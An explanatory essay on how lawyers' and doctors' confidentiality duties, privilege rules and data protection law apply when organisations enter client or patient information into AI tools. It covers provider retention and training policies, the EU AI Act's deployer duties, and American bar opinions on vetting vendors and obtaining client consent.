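# Professional confidentiality duties as a model for the obligations of organisations that use AI tools

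## Confidentiality, privilege and the organisations that use AI tools

Professional confidentiality is the duty of lawyers, doctors and some other professionals to keep secret what they learn about the people they serve. AI tools create a new problem for this duty because most of them run on machines outside the user's control, so whatever a user types into one leaves the user's office. The professions' rules on outside technology companies therefore determine how lawyers and doctors may use AI. They could also be a model for the many organisations that use the same tools without a professional licence, such as debt charities and letting agencies.

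Suppose a solicitor pastes a client's file into ChatGPT to get a summary, and a family doctor pastes in a patient's notes to get a draft referral letter. Similar disclosures have happened. The law firm Birketts recounts a 2026 British immigration case in which a solicitor told the tribunal that he had uploaded client documents to ChatGPT. In the Netherlands, a family doctor's assistant entered patients' private details into a chatbot. Dutch News' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024) reports that the details ended up on the technology company's servers and that the company may have trained its software on them.

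In both imagined cases, the text goes to the provider, the company that runs the AI model. The provider now holds everything in the file, including the parts irrelevant to the summary or the letter. People often confuse the duty of confidentiality, privilege and data protection law, but whether the solicitor or the doctor has done wrong, and what follows, depends on which of these we consider.

### Three different rules

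The duty of confidentiality is the widest. American states base their rules for lawyers on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), and Model Rule 1.6(a) forbids lawyers to reveal "information relating to representation of a client", with limited exceptions. *§ 38.02 Professional Responsibility Distinguished*, a treatise section on the subject, explains that this covers all the information a lawyer obtains through the representation, whatever its source, in or out of court. It includes something a hostile witness let slip or a fact the lawyer found in an old newspaper. Doctors owe their patients a comparable duty.

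Attorney-client privilege is much more limited than the duty of confidentiality. It is a rule of evidence that matters only when someone uses legal process to seek what a client and lawyer told each other. In a *Memorandum* of February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, listed the usual elements: a communication between client and attorney, intended to be and in fact kept confidential, for the purpose of getting or giving legal advice. Courts read these elements narrowly because every successful claim of privilege takes relevant evidence out of the case. A related rule, work product protection, keeps a side's preparations for litigation out of its opponent's hands. A comment to the Kansas rules, on the website of the Kansas 16th Judicial District, counts work product as part of privilege, while Washington Courts' *Rules of Professional Conduct (RPC)* list it separately, but the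 difference matters little. Lawyers call the loss of either protection waiver, and the usual cause is disclosure to an outsider.

Data protection law applies even without a relationship of trust. It covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, and binds any organisation that handles such data, including a plumbing firm. In the EU the main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The US has no general federal equivalent, only statutes for particular sectors. The most important of these for doctors is HIPAA, the health privacy law.

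A disclosure to an AI tool can easily involve professional confidentiality, privilege or data protection law without involving the other two. If a lawyer pastes in a supplier's letter about a client's unpatented process, she reveals information about the representation and, without the client's permission, probably breaches her duty of confidentiality. But the letter was never a communication between lawyer and client, so it has no attorney-client privilege to lose, and if it names no individual, the GDPR does not apply either. If the client instead pastes in the lawyer's advice, the client may well lose the privilege, as Rakoff held in *United States v. Heppner*, but the lawyer has breached no duty, because clients are free to disclose their own secrets. A letting agent who pastes in a tenant's bank statements has no professional duty to breach and no privilege to waive, but in Europe still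 has a problem under the GDPR.

When employees enter personal data into a chatbot, the kind of GDPR problem this creates depends on whether their employer allowed it. The Dutch data protection authority, in a warning reported by Privacy-Web, treats it as a data breach if employees do this on their own initiative and against their employer's rules, as happened at the doctor's practice. If the employer's policy allows it, the authority does not consider it a data breach but still considers it unlawful in many cases.

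A single upload can also breach all three sets of rules. In *Munir*, the immigration case with the solicitor, the UK's Upper Tribunal said that putting confidential documents into what it called an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT, is "to place this information on ...", which breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. The headnote, reproduced by Derecho Artificial, adds that such conduct might warrant referral to the solicitors' regulator and should in any event be reported to the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law.

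Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* points out that the label is wrong, because ChatGPT is a proprietary service that runs on its owner's systems. According to Law Gazette, the tribunal meant to contrast open systems, like the free version of ChatGPT, with closed ones, like a private instance of Microsoft Copilot. The larger claim, that the text enters the public domain, depends on what happens to the text after the user submits it.

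### The path of a prompt

A prompt is the text or file that a user sends to an AI tool. It travels to the provider's servers, where the model processes it and sends back an answer. The provider usually needs the prompt for only a few seconds or minutes to do this. What happens next depends on the product and the contract. The provider may keep a log of the prompt and the answer (retention). Its software may scan for misuse, and its staff may read what the software flags (abuse monitoring). The provider may also use the prompt to train later models, in which case deleting the log does not undo the training.

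The model can answer without any of these later steps, so a provider can agree to leave them out, and some providers do so for business customers. Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the answer after processing the request, with listed exceptions. Most other users get the defaults. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed the policies of four large providers as of autumn 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both trained on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out, and both exempted enterprise customers. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Plus subscribers like free users in this respect. If a user who had opted out gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI could still train on the whole conversation. It also kept text from ChatGPT's "Temporary Chat" for up to 30 days. Google kept conversations that its human reviewers had seen, even when the user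 deleted them.

The paper is a polemic, and some of its headings overstate the evidence, such as "forever" where most of the policies cited give a term of years. But it quotes the policies directly, and it is fairly clear from them that what happens to a prompt depends heavily on the type of account. The details go out of date quickly. For example, Anthropic reversed its consumer default on training in September 2025, while Mireshghallah and Li were writing.

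The tribunal's description is therefore wrong for the ordinary case. Text in a company's log is not on the public internet, though it can end up there. Mireshghallah and Li cite more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok that public links exposed. In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, the barrister Peter Fields argues that lawyers should read *Munir* differently in light of what actually happens to the document. That seems right for privilege, where the issue is whether the communication stayed confidential, because leaving text unread in a log for 30 days is different from publishing it. The duty of confidentiality is stricter. A lawyer who shows a client's file to one outside company without authority has revealed it, whether or not anyone else sees it.

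Following the same path helps to define "open" and "closed" tools. A private Copilot instance normally runs on Microsoft's machines, so the text leaves the office with either kind of tool. The two differ in what the company may do with the text afterwards, which depends on the contract and on settings that a user cannot see in the chat window.

### Deployers and the EU AI Act

The solicitor's firm, the doctor's practice and the letting agency are all deployers under the AI Act, the EU's general statute on AI, because they use an AI tool in their own work. Article 3, as consolidated in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in the course of a personal non-professional activity. Someone asking a chatbot about their own divorce is therefore not a deployer. The Act applies to deployers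 based in the EU, and to those elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU, so it could cover a New York firm with a client in Paris.

The Act defines a provider slightly differently from the definition above, as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A company that sells a branded legal research tool built on somebody else's model is therefore a provider under the Act, even if every prompt goes to the model's owner. Confidentiality depends on who receives the text, so it is more useful here to define the provider as the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The company selling a branded tool may be a second recipient.

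Most of the Act's requirements for deployers do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved several dates. The official text is in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Two law firms, Cooley and Orrick (*EU AI Act Update*, 2026), give the same timetable for high-risk systems.

| What a deployer must do | Applies from |
|---|---|
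| Keep away from the practices that Article 5 prohibits | 2 February 2025 (for the new bans on making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, 2 December 2026) |
| Support the AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, in softer terms since 27 July 2026 |
| Label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Meet the Article 26 duties for high-risk uses such as employment, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
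| Meet the Article 26 duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The AI literacy duty is the only duty now in force that bears on the solicitor or the doctor. The labelling duty concerns what deployers publish, and Angene (2026) explains in *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* that it does not apply to text over which a human has exercised editorial control. The literacy duty used to require deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of knowledge. Deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the change to the burden on smaller enterprises and the view that one strict duty would not suit every deployer. Article 4 still begins with what providers and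 deployers "shall" do. Support from the Commission and the member states is additional, although Cooley's summary could leave a reader thinking that the duty has passed to them.

The provisions that take effect later will not create a duty of confidence either. Under Article 26, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversight, suspend use and report when a risk appears, and tell workers and others when the system affects them. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months where they control them, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Keeping logs adds to the stored material, which someone protecting a client's secrets would rather keep to a minimum. In any case, a chatbot that summarises a file is not obviously a high-risk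 use. Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR and existing law on confidential communications unchanged, so a European firm has to consult those laws and its professional rules to find out whether it may paste in a client's file.

### Why look to the professions

The GDPR protects personal data but not commercial secrets such as an unpatented process. The AI Act focuses on safety and fundamental rights, and places many of its heavier obligations on those who build and sell AI systems. Professional confidentiality rules cover both personal and commercial secrets, and they bind the professional who uses the technology. A lawyer who chooses a consumer account that allows training on client data is responsible for that choice, even if the provider has complied with its terms. There is a practical case for placing the duty on the deployer, who chooses the account, agrees the contract and decides what to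 paste into the tool, while the client or patient usually has no say and may never hear about it.

The professions also have experience applying confidentiality duties to outside vendors and new technology. In 1995 the ABA advised lawyers on computer maintenance companies with access to client files, and its Formal Opinion 512 of 2024 applied existing rules to generative AI. HIPAA has for years required hospitals to have a written contract with any vendor that handles patient records for them. A deployer without a professional licence could adopt much of this existing practice.

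Whether a professional's duty of confidentiality should extend to unlicensed organisations depends partly on its purpose. The comment from the Kansas 16th Judicial District gives the traditional reason, which is that confidentiality encourages clients to speak fully and frankly, even about embarrassing or legally damaging matters. People also tell debt charities embarrassing and damaging things, and a charity cannot do much for them if they hold back. On that reasoning, the charity's lack of a licence looks like a historical accident and a weak reason to exempt it from the duty.

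Enforcement is the harder problem. The Upper Tribunal could threaten to refer the solicitor to his regulator, and when Rakoff explained why a conversation with an AI tool is not privileged, he quoted a description of the lawyer as "a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties and is subject to discipline". Nobody can strike off a letting agency as they can a solicitor. If the agency adopts the lawyers' rules voluntarily, its customers can rely only on its word and on the rights they already had under contract and data protection law.

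## How bar rules require lawyers to vet a technology vendor

The American rules that govern what a lawyer may send to an AI provider do not mention AI. The New York State Bar Association's *Talking to AI Could Talk You Out of Attorney-Client Privilege* says the state's Rules of Professional Conduct "have not changed even one letter" in response to it. Most of the requirements come from two short paragraphs of Model Rule 1.6, and bar committees have spent about thirty years deciding what the duty of confidentiality requires with each new kind of vendor.

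Paragraph (a) prohibits a lawyer from revealing client information unless the client gives informed consent, the client has implicitly permitted it as part of the representation, or a listed exception applies, for instance to prevent a death or obey a court order. Paragraph (c), which the ABA added in 2012, requires lawyers to make "reasonable efforts" to prevent accidental or unauthorised disclosure of client information, and unauthorised access to it.

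Paragraph (c) covers accidents and intruders, and a lawyer who took sensible precautions has not broken it even if a thief gets the file. Pasting a file into an AI tool is deliberate, so paragraph (a) applies first, and it has no exception for lawyers who took precautions. Most uses of technology are allowed under (a) because the client has implicitly permitted them. Lawyers have always handed client papers to copy shops and storage companies without asking each time, because a client who hires a lawyer accepts what the work ordinarily involves. Bar committees have extended this implied permission to technology companies, on condition that the lawyer chooses the company with care. Vetting therefore helps to make the disclosure permissible under (a), and it is also a large part of the effort that (c) requires.

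### Comment 18 applied to two documents

Comment 18, the ABA's note on paragraph (c), lists five factors for judging whether a lawyer's efforts were reasonable: the sensitivity of the information, the likelihood of disclosure without further safeguards, the cost of those safeguards, the difficulty of putting them in place, and the extent to which they would hinder the lawyer in representing clients. A client can also require extra security or give informed consent to less.

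Suppose a lawyer wants an AI tool to pick out the unusual clauses in a 30-page shop lease for a client who runs a bakery. The information is not very sensitive, since the landlord wrote the lease and a competitor would learn little from it except the rent. If the provider has promised not to train on the text, disclosure is unlikely. Taking out the client's name takes a few minutes. Running a model on the firm's own computers would cost more than the whole job is worth, and the bakery would gain nothing from it. A business account with acceptable terms is probably enough. The same type of lease could need more protection if the tenant were hiding from a violent former partner, because the address on the first page would then be the most sensitive thing in the file.

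Suppose the same lawyer has twelve pages of notes from an interview with an employee who says that the finance director is paying bribes. The company does not know who the employee is. The provider and the contract are the same as before, so a leak is no more likely, but it could end the employee's career. Removing the name does little good if only one person attended the meetings that the notes describe. It is hard to call the upload reasonable when the lawyer could summarise the notes by hand in an hour and avoid any risk of a leak from the provider.

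The answer may change if the investigation also turns up 40,000 emails. At a minute each, reading them would take about 670 hours and cost roughly $200,000 at $300 an hour. Refusing to use AI would then seriously hinder the representation, and the reasonable choice may be a tool with a stricter contract or one that runs on the firm's own servers.

American negligence law has a similar formula. The judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that a person is careless to skip a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). If exposing the employee would do $3 million of damage, an hour's work at $300 is worth doing when the chance of a leak is above one in 10,000. If removing the name from the lease costs $25 of the lawyer's time and exposure would do $1,000 of damage, the chance of a leak would have to be above one in 40. These figures are invented,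 and Comment 18 does not prescribe this calculation or assign any weights. A lawyer can make a fair guess at B and L, but has almost no idea of P for a given provider. The questions that bar committees tell lawyers to ask a vendor are mostly indirect ways of estimating P.

### From email to the cloud

Bar committees developed these questions as lawyers adopted new technologies. Under the ABA's 1995 opinion on computer maintenance companies, lawyers had to make reasonable efforts to ensure that such a company had procedures for protecting client information. Formal Opinion 99-413 (1999), on unencrypted email, required less. The committee allowed lawyers to send client information this way because email offered a reasonable expectation of privacy, much as the post and the telephone did, and because the law forbade interception. Lawyers did not have to investigate the companies that carried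 the messages, but they were to consult the client about how to send highly sensitive information. The opinion established that lawyers need not use the safest method available, and that legal protection against snooping counts as well as technical protection.

Formal Opinion 08-451 (2008) dealt with firms outsourcing document review and other work to companies, some of them abroad, whose staff would read client files. Here the committee did expect an investigation. It advised lawyers to check the company's references and backgrounds, the security of its premises and network, and perhaps even how it handled refuse. They were to find out whether the company also worked for the client's opponents, and whether a foreign court could seize the documents. The committee strongly advised a written confidentiality agreement. It also held that implied permission to share client information did not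 cover outsiders whom the firm could not effectively supervise, so the client had to consent.

In the same year, the New York State Bar Association's ethics committee considered free email services that scanned messages to place advertisements. Its Opinion 820 allowed lawyers to use them because only a computer read the messages. The committee said it would have decided otherwise if people reviewed the emails or if the company reserved a right to disclose them to third parties. Few of the older opinions are as relevant to AI tools, whose vendors may use both software and human readers to monitor for abuse.

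With cloud storage, the emphasis moved to the contract. New York State's Opinion 842 (2010) advised lawyers to make sure that the storage company had an enforceable obligation to keep the data confidential and secure, and would notify the lawyer if it was served with legal process for client information. It also advised them to investigate the company's security and its ability to wipe the data or move it to another host. If the company later had a breach, the lawyer had to find out whether the firm's clients were affected, tell any who were, and stop using the service until the company had fixed the problem.

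Iowa's Opinion 11-01 (2011) turned much of this into a list of questions. The commercial questions were whether the company was solid, where it did business, whether its licence agreement limited damages or gave it rights over the data, and what happened to the files if the lawyer stopped paying. The Iowa committee acknowledged that many lawyers could not do this research themselves and said they could rely on the due diligence of independent companies, bar associations or qualified employees. Florida's Opinion 12-3 (2013) largely adopted the New York and Iowa advice, and added that a lawyer should consider keeping especially sensitive material off the service or giving it extra protection.

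The outsourcing opinion made client consent a general requirement, but none of these three cloud opinions did. The difference makes sense if a storage company, like a warehouse, has no reason to look at what it stores, while an outsourced reviewer reads every page. An AI provider fits neither description well, because its machines process every word but its staff ordinarily don't read them.

By 2017, hackers were attacking law firms often enough that the ABA revisited its guidance on email. In *Safeguarding Client Data*, Ries quotes the resulting opinion, soon revised as 477R, in which the committee observed that law enforcement discusses data loss in terms of "when" and not "if". Lawyers could still use unencrypted email for routine messages. For anything else, they had to apply the Comment 18 factors case by case, and might need encryption or another channel. The committee thus no longer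 treated any technology as safe enough for client information in general. It also told lawyers to vet the vendors of their communication tools, including the vendors' hiring practices.

### Opinion 512's vendor checklist

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies most of this guidance to AI. Muchman (2024), a law professor on the committee that issued it, quotes its basic instruction that lawyers must evaluate the risk of disclosure before they enter client information into a tool. For self-learning tools, which learn from what users enter, the committee also requires the client's informed consent. For vetting vendors, it refers lawyers to the earlier opinions and lists the steps those opinions suggest.

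The lawyer should first ensure that the tool's configuration preserves confidentiality and that the provider's obligation to do so is enforceable. The committee puts these requirements in one clause, but they are separate. The provider may be free to change a setting that turns off training, whereas it cannot rewrite a contractual obligation alone. That obligation is worth little without somewhere to enforce it, which is presumably why the outsourcing advice, as Muchman reports, includes checking for an accessible legal forum. The provider also usually makes its promise to the firm, and the client, whose secret it is, has not signed anything.

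The provider should also notify the lawyer of a breach or of legal process such as a subpoena. After a breach, the client may need to change a password or warn a business partner. The lawyer needs to know about a subpoena in order to object to it, since the provider has no particular interest in defending the client's privilege. A court can forbid the provider to tell the lawyer, so the most the lawyer can realistically get is a promise of notice where the law allows.

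The lawyer should then investigate the tool's reliability and security. In practice this means looking for encryption, limits on which employees can see customer data, and an outside auditor's report. The committee warns that the servers behind AI tools can fail and are attractive to attackers. An AI provider's own security matters more than that of a company storing encrypted files. The storage opinions' remedy for weak security was to encrypt the files first and keep the key, so that a thief could not read them. Lawyers cannot do the same with an ordinary hosted model, because it cannot summarise a file that it receives in encrypted form.

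Limits on liability come under the same heading. The committee does not forbid lawyers to accept them, since a ban would make it almost impossible to use commercial software. A common clause caps the provider's liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, which is $360 on a subscription of $30 a month. Any loss to a client above the cap would fall on the client, the firm or its insurer, so the cap roughly indicates how much risk the firm is taking on.

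A lawyer needs to know how long a provider keeps client files, both while the service is running and after it ends. A firm that cancels an account may assume that its files are deleted, when the contract lets the provider keep them for a further period or keep some categories for longer. The storage opinions dealt with whether a company could wipe its copies. But deleting data does not undo training on it, so a lawyer who asks an AI provider only about deletion can get a truthful, reassuring answer and still miss the main risk, which is that the files are used for training.

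The last of these questions is whether the provider claims to own the data. It has become less useful than the others, because a provider can agree that the customer owns every word and still take a licence to use the text to "improve services", which is nearly as bad for confidentiality as owning it. Lawyers should read the licence clause together with the ownership clause.

The checklist works quite well for a single company that stores files. It works less well for a branded legal tool built on another company's model, because the lawyer's contract is with the seller of the tool, and the seller's answers are reliable only if its own contract with the model provider supports them. The checklist also doesn't directly cover whether the provider's staff may read prompts, although New York's committee said its view of email scanning would depend on that kind of access.

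### The state bars at the end of 2026

Many states have issued their own guidance, and they largely agree. The Alaska Bar Association's Ethics Opinion 2025-1 lists opinions from Texas, North Carolina, Missouri, Kentucky, Florida and the District of Columbia among those that reached similar conclusions. NetForLawyers (2026), which keeps a running list, finds that the opinions commonly warn against putting client secrets into public AI models. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, since the committees read and cite each other and the ABA. Still, a lawyer who moves from one state to another will find much the same advice.

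The Alabama State Bar's Formal Opinion 2026-01, *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), is a recent example. Its confidentiality section is headed "Input Is Disclosure", though the text states only that entering client information "may constitute disclosure to third parties under some platforms' terms of service". Lawyers must understand how the provider handles data, and must keep identifiable client information out of the tool unless adequate safeguards exist. The bar also treats choosing a vendor as a matter of competence, so a lawyer who picks a tool without checking its accuracy or retention policy may have failed in that duty before entering any information.

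Two details of the Alabama opinion could mislead. It tells lawyers to prefer paid enterprise versions to free consumer ones, but some consumer accounts are also paid. ChatGPT Plus, for example, cost $20 a month and had the same training default as the free version. The bar's glossary describes a closed system as a "paid, contractually governed version", which could lead a lawyer to assume wrongly that any paid account is safe. The opinion also requires informed consent "when confidentiality risks cannot be eliminated". Sending text to another company always carries some risk, so on a literal reading Alabama lawyers would need consent every time. The bar probably meant risks that remain serious after reasonable safeguards, which would fit Comment 18, since it calls for reasonable efforts and allows for some remaining risk.

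The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved a much longer document, *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 31 October 2026. Its 96 pages include two guidelines on confidentiality, 6A ("Confidentiality and Data Governance") and 6B ("Preserving and Maintaining Confidentiality When Using AI Tools"). Separate guidelines cover the supervision of vendors (9D) and AI systems authorised to act (9E). The commentary on confidentiality takes up about three pages, compared with nineteen for competence.

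According to Legal Tech Monitor's *New York Bar Association New AI Guidance* (2024), which summarised a report by the association's task force on AI, the task force had already told lawyers in 2024 to keep monitoring a provider rather than check it only once. Lawyers were also to get assurance that the provider would protect each client's information and keep it segregated. New York City's separate bar association addressed the distinction between closed systems and tools that share what users enter in its Opinion 2024-5, which the lawyer and columnist Nicole Black (2024) described that September.

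The newest guidance is moving from chatbots to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Oregon's bar decided in February 2026 that firms may use agents to take details from prospective clients. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) gives the answer as "Yes, qualified", and confidentiality is among the qualifications. Robert's *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (2026) reported on 3 December that a proposed Florida opinion would prohibit agents from taking depositions or negotiating claims.

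### Which of these texts bind

Most of the documents discussed so far do not bind anyone. The ABA is a voluntary association, and its Model Rules have no force until a state adopts them, often with changes. The Rule 1.6 published by North Dakota Courts includes the ABA's sentence on reasonable efforts, but as paragraph (d). New York changed the substance of the rule to protect "confidential information", which is information gained during or relating to the representation that is privileged, that is likely to embarrass or harm the client, or that the client has asked the lawyer to keep secret. The definition excludes information generally known in the local community or the relevant trade. A New York lawyer may therefore be freer to paste a harmless document into an AI tool than a lawyer in a state that follows the ABA text.

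| Text | Force |
|---|---|
| A state's own Rule 1.6 | Binds lawyers licensed there, who risk discipline if they break it |
| ABA Model Rule 1.6 | None until a state adopts it |
| Comment 18 | A guide to interpretation; New York's courts adopted the rules without the comments |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Persuasive |
| Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01 | The bar's reading of binding rules; creates no new duties |
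| New York State Bar guidelines, including 6A and 6B | Persuasive; not an amendment to the state's rules |

The last row follows *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026), an article by the vendor Captain Compliance. The article is right on this point because the state's courts make the rules, not the bar association. The courts have made one rule about AI, Part 161, which requires lawyers who use AI for court papers to review those papers carefully, according to the New York Unified Court System's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026). The rule is binding, but it concerns the accuracy of what lawyers file and does not cover choosing a provider.

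The ABA's opinions matter even though they are only persuasive. Muchman describes them as written to guide courts as well as lawyers, and a disciplinary panel deciding whether a lawyer's efforts were reasonable will naturally look at what the bar had advised. Having followed that advice is a good defence, and a lawyer who ignored it will have to explain why. But few cases have tested this. *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made lawyers nervous about ChatGPT, was about invented citations, which are much easier for a judge to notice than a careless choice of vendor.

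Some would like firmer rules. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reported in August 2026 that a New York City Bar committee had called for a national AI framework inside the Model Rules. *Assessing Risk & Protecting Personal Data* (Cook, 2026) proposes the EU's approach as a model for the ABA. More specific rules would help lawyers who want a definite answer. But they would become outdated quickly, whereas a standard of reasonable efforts written before ChatGPT existed still gives sensible results for the lease and the interview notes.

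### Whether a small firm can do it

Alabama's bar points out that the duties are the same for firms of every size, but small firms have fewer resources for meeting them. Walter (2026), in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw*, complains that the opinions assume an infrastructure most practices lack. At a large firm, a committee reviews the vendor with help from IT security and the general counsel. In a solo practice, one lawyer does all of this work, and most American lawyers, he notes, work in firms of five or fewer. Insurers add to the pressure by asking about AI when a firm renews its malpractice cover, and some require a written policy.

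Walter, a practising lawyer who advises businesses on AI, recommends treating vetting as contract review, which every lawyer can do. He suggests that the lawyer read the terms of service and privacy policy to find out whether the vendor trains on inputs, whether the customer can opt out, how long the vendor keeps the data, and who can see it. If the answer is unclear, he says, the lawyer should not use the tool. The lawyer records the review in a short memo. For a training record, the lawyer spends about fifteen minutes a quarter on the latest bar guidance and notes it in a log.

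This is good advice, but the questions don't cover notice, liability, ownership or whether the promises are enforceable. The answers to those are in the same documents and take little longer to find. A quarterly review may also be too slow. A lawyer with a consumer Claude account who checked the terms in August 2025 and again in November could have missed Anthropic's new training default for weeks. A business contract that requires the provider to give notice before changing its terms is safer than relying on a reminder to check them.

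Lawyers cannot assess a vendor's security just by reading its terms of use. The terms state the provider's promises, and a breach is usually something the provider had promised to prevent. Similarly, a privacy policy doesn't show whether employees share passwords. Wisconsin Lawyer's *Closed Source, Open Liability* (2026) warns that even sophisticated systems can expose confidential information, and recommends reviewing the firm's own safeguards as well as the vendor's contract. Opinion 512 treats the terms as a starting point and suggests consulting IT or cybersecurity experts, which a solo lawyer may not be able to afford for every tool.

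Large firms probably can't vet a provider much better than solo lawyers can. They can send a long questionnaire, but they still rely on the provider's answers and an auditor's report, because no law firm is going to inspect the data centres of OpenAI or Google. Their main advantage is bargaining power. A firm with a thousand lawyers can ask for a higher liability cap or earlier notice of a subpoena, while a solo lawyer must accept the standard contract or go elsewhere.

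In 2011 the Iowa committee conceded that lawyers may rely on due diligence done by others, which seems the most practical idea in this line of opinions. Walter asks for something similar, a list of vetted tools that the bar would keep up to date. The list would have to specify the type of account and the settings, because using the same chatbot can be acceptable on one plan and a breach of confidence on another. It could go out of date between revisions, and a bar association might not want to be blamed if an approved vendor leaks client information. Even so, one competent review shared by thousands of lawyers is likely to be better than leaving each of them to do a hurried one.

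Until someone provides that, a small firm can do more by sorting its documents by sensitivity than by investigating its provider. For the bakery's lease, reading the terms of a business account with an established provider and checking the settings is probably a reasonable effort, even though the lawyer has learned little about the provider's security. No amount of such reading is enough for the whistleblower's interview notes, so the lawyer should write that summary without the AI tool.

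## Training on client information and the need for consent

A lawyer who has properly vetted a storage company can usually send it client files without asking the client. For self-learning tools, ABA Formal Opinion 512 requires the client's informed consent as well as vetting. The more tools count as self-learning, the more often lawyers have to ask. The case for the rule rests partly on how often AI models repeat text from their training data, which researchers have measured.

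### The committee's argument

The committee worries that a self-learning tool may use one person's text to answer someone else. For example, a lawyer might enter the terms of a client's planned takeover, and another user might later ask what companies in that industry sell for. If the answer includes the takeover price, the tool has disclosed the client's confidential information to that user.

The committee thinks this can happen even if only one firm uses the tool. The figure might reach a colleague on the wrong side of an ethical wall, the barrier that keeps lawyers on one matter away from information about another. Or a colleague might put the figure in a letter to a different client or in a court filing without realising that it came from a client. The Bar Examiner quotes the committee's conclusion that the output of many self-learning tools "could lead directly or indirectly to the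 disclosure" of client information, so the lawyer must get consent before entering any.

A lawyer who enters no client information does not need consent. The committee's example is using the tool to generate ideas. A lawyer can ask for ten arguments against a non-compete clause without revealing anything, but each added fact about the employee makes the question riskier. The right test for a prompt seems to be the one in an ABA comment on Rule 1.6, which allows lawyers to discuss hypothetical cases with outsiders if there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could identify the client or the situation.

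Where the lawyer does need consent, the opinion requires an explanation that covers:

- why the lawyer thinks the tool is worth using, and how it will help the client
- what kinds of client information the lawyer will enter
- how great the risk is, including the risk that later users of the tool will get access to the information
- how other people could use the information against the client

The ABA's general definition of informed consent, in Model Rule 1.0(e), also requires the lawyer to explain the reasonably available alternatives, which here would include doing the work by hand or using a tool that does not learn from client information.

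A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough for consent, as Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* also notes. Clients sign that letter at the start, when the lawyer often does not know which documents the case will produce or which tool would help with them. A general clause therefore can't include most of what is on the list. A letter that named the tool, the documents and the risk might be enough, since the committee objected to general wording.

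The size of the risk is the hardest item to explain. A lawyer can easily describe what a rival bidder would do with a takeover price, but has no figure for the chance that the rival will get it from a chatbot. The lawyer can honestly say only that the chance is probably small and that nobody knows how small. Some clients will accept that explanation, but it gives them less information than the committee seems to expect.

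### Two readings of the opinion

The opinion is not entirely consistent about which tools require consent. The part on confidentiality limits the requirement to self-learning tools. The part on communication doesn't repeat that limit. It says that lawyers must tell clients and get their consent before entering their information into "the GAI tool" (generative AI).

The Bar Examiner presents consent as necessary only for self-learning tools. Business Law Today reads the opinion more broadly, as advice to get informed consent before using client confidences in any generative AI tool. It says the committee "recommends" this, which is weaker than the opinion's own word, "required".

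The narrow reading is more convincing. The sentence in the communication part refers back to the discussion of confidentiality, so "the GAI tool" most naturally means the kind of tool discussed there. The committee also says that lawyers sometimes need not tell clients that they use AI, which would make little sense if every upload needed consent. The committee based the rule on the risk that the text may appear in answers to other people, and that reason does not apply to a tool that learns nothing from its users.

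Asking every client for consent still protects against mistakes about whether a tool is self-learning. The committee gives no test for deciding this, and a lawyer who misunderstands the provider's terms may breach the duty of confidentiality without knowing it. But if every matter comes with a consent form, clients soon sign it without reading it, which is what the committee was trying to prevent.

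Mondaq's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes that state bars are free to depart from the ABA, and their positions differ. Florida's Opinion 24-1, published six months before the ABA's, recommended consent before a lawyer discloses confidential information to any outside company's generative AI program. New York City's Opinion 2024-5 ties the need for consent to whether a system shares what users enter, which is close to the narrow reading. Alabama's opinion, taken literally, is close to the wide reading.

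California's guidance focuses on the tool. Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* quotes its instruction that lawyers "must not input any confidential information" into an AI product without adequate protections, and must anonymise what they do enter. This has an advantage over the ABA's approach, because agreeing to the use of a badly protected tool does not make a client safer. However, anonymising a file can remove details that the lawyer needs the tool to analyse, and a client might reasonably prefer to accept the risk of leaving them in.

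The ABA's rule has had critics from the start. Katten's lawyers called the opinion cautious and thought it might not fully account for what AI could do for legal practice. Zuva, which sells AI software for reviewing contracts, described the passage on self-learning tools as the opinion's "most problematic and impactful section". Zuva has a commercial interest in lawyers not having to ask clients for consent. But the passage's claim that self-learning tools raise the risk of disclosure "by their very nature" is a factual one, and the committee conceded that changes in the technology could alter its conclusion.

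### What training does to a text

The provider of a large chatbot normally trains a model, fixes its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its answers) and then releases it. The parameters stay the same while the model answers a lawyer's question, so the lawyer's text can affect the model only if the provider later includes it in the training data for a new version. The term "self-learning" suggests a tool that absorbs each prompt as it arrives, which the large chatbots do not normally do.

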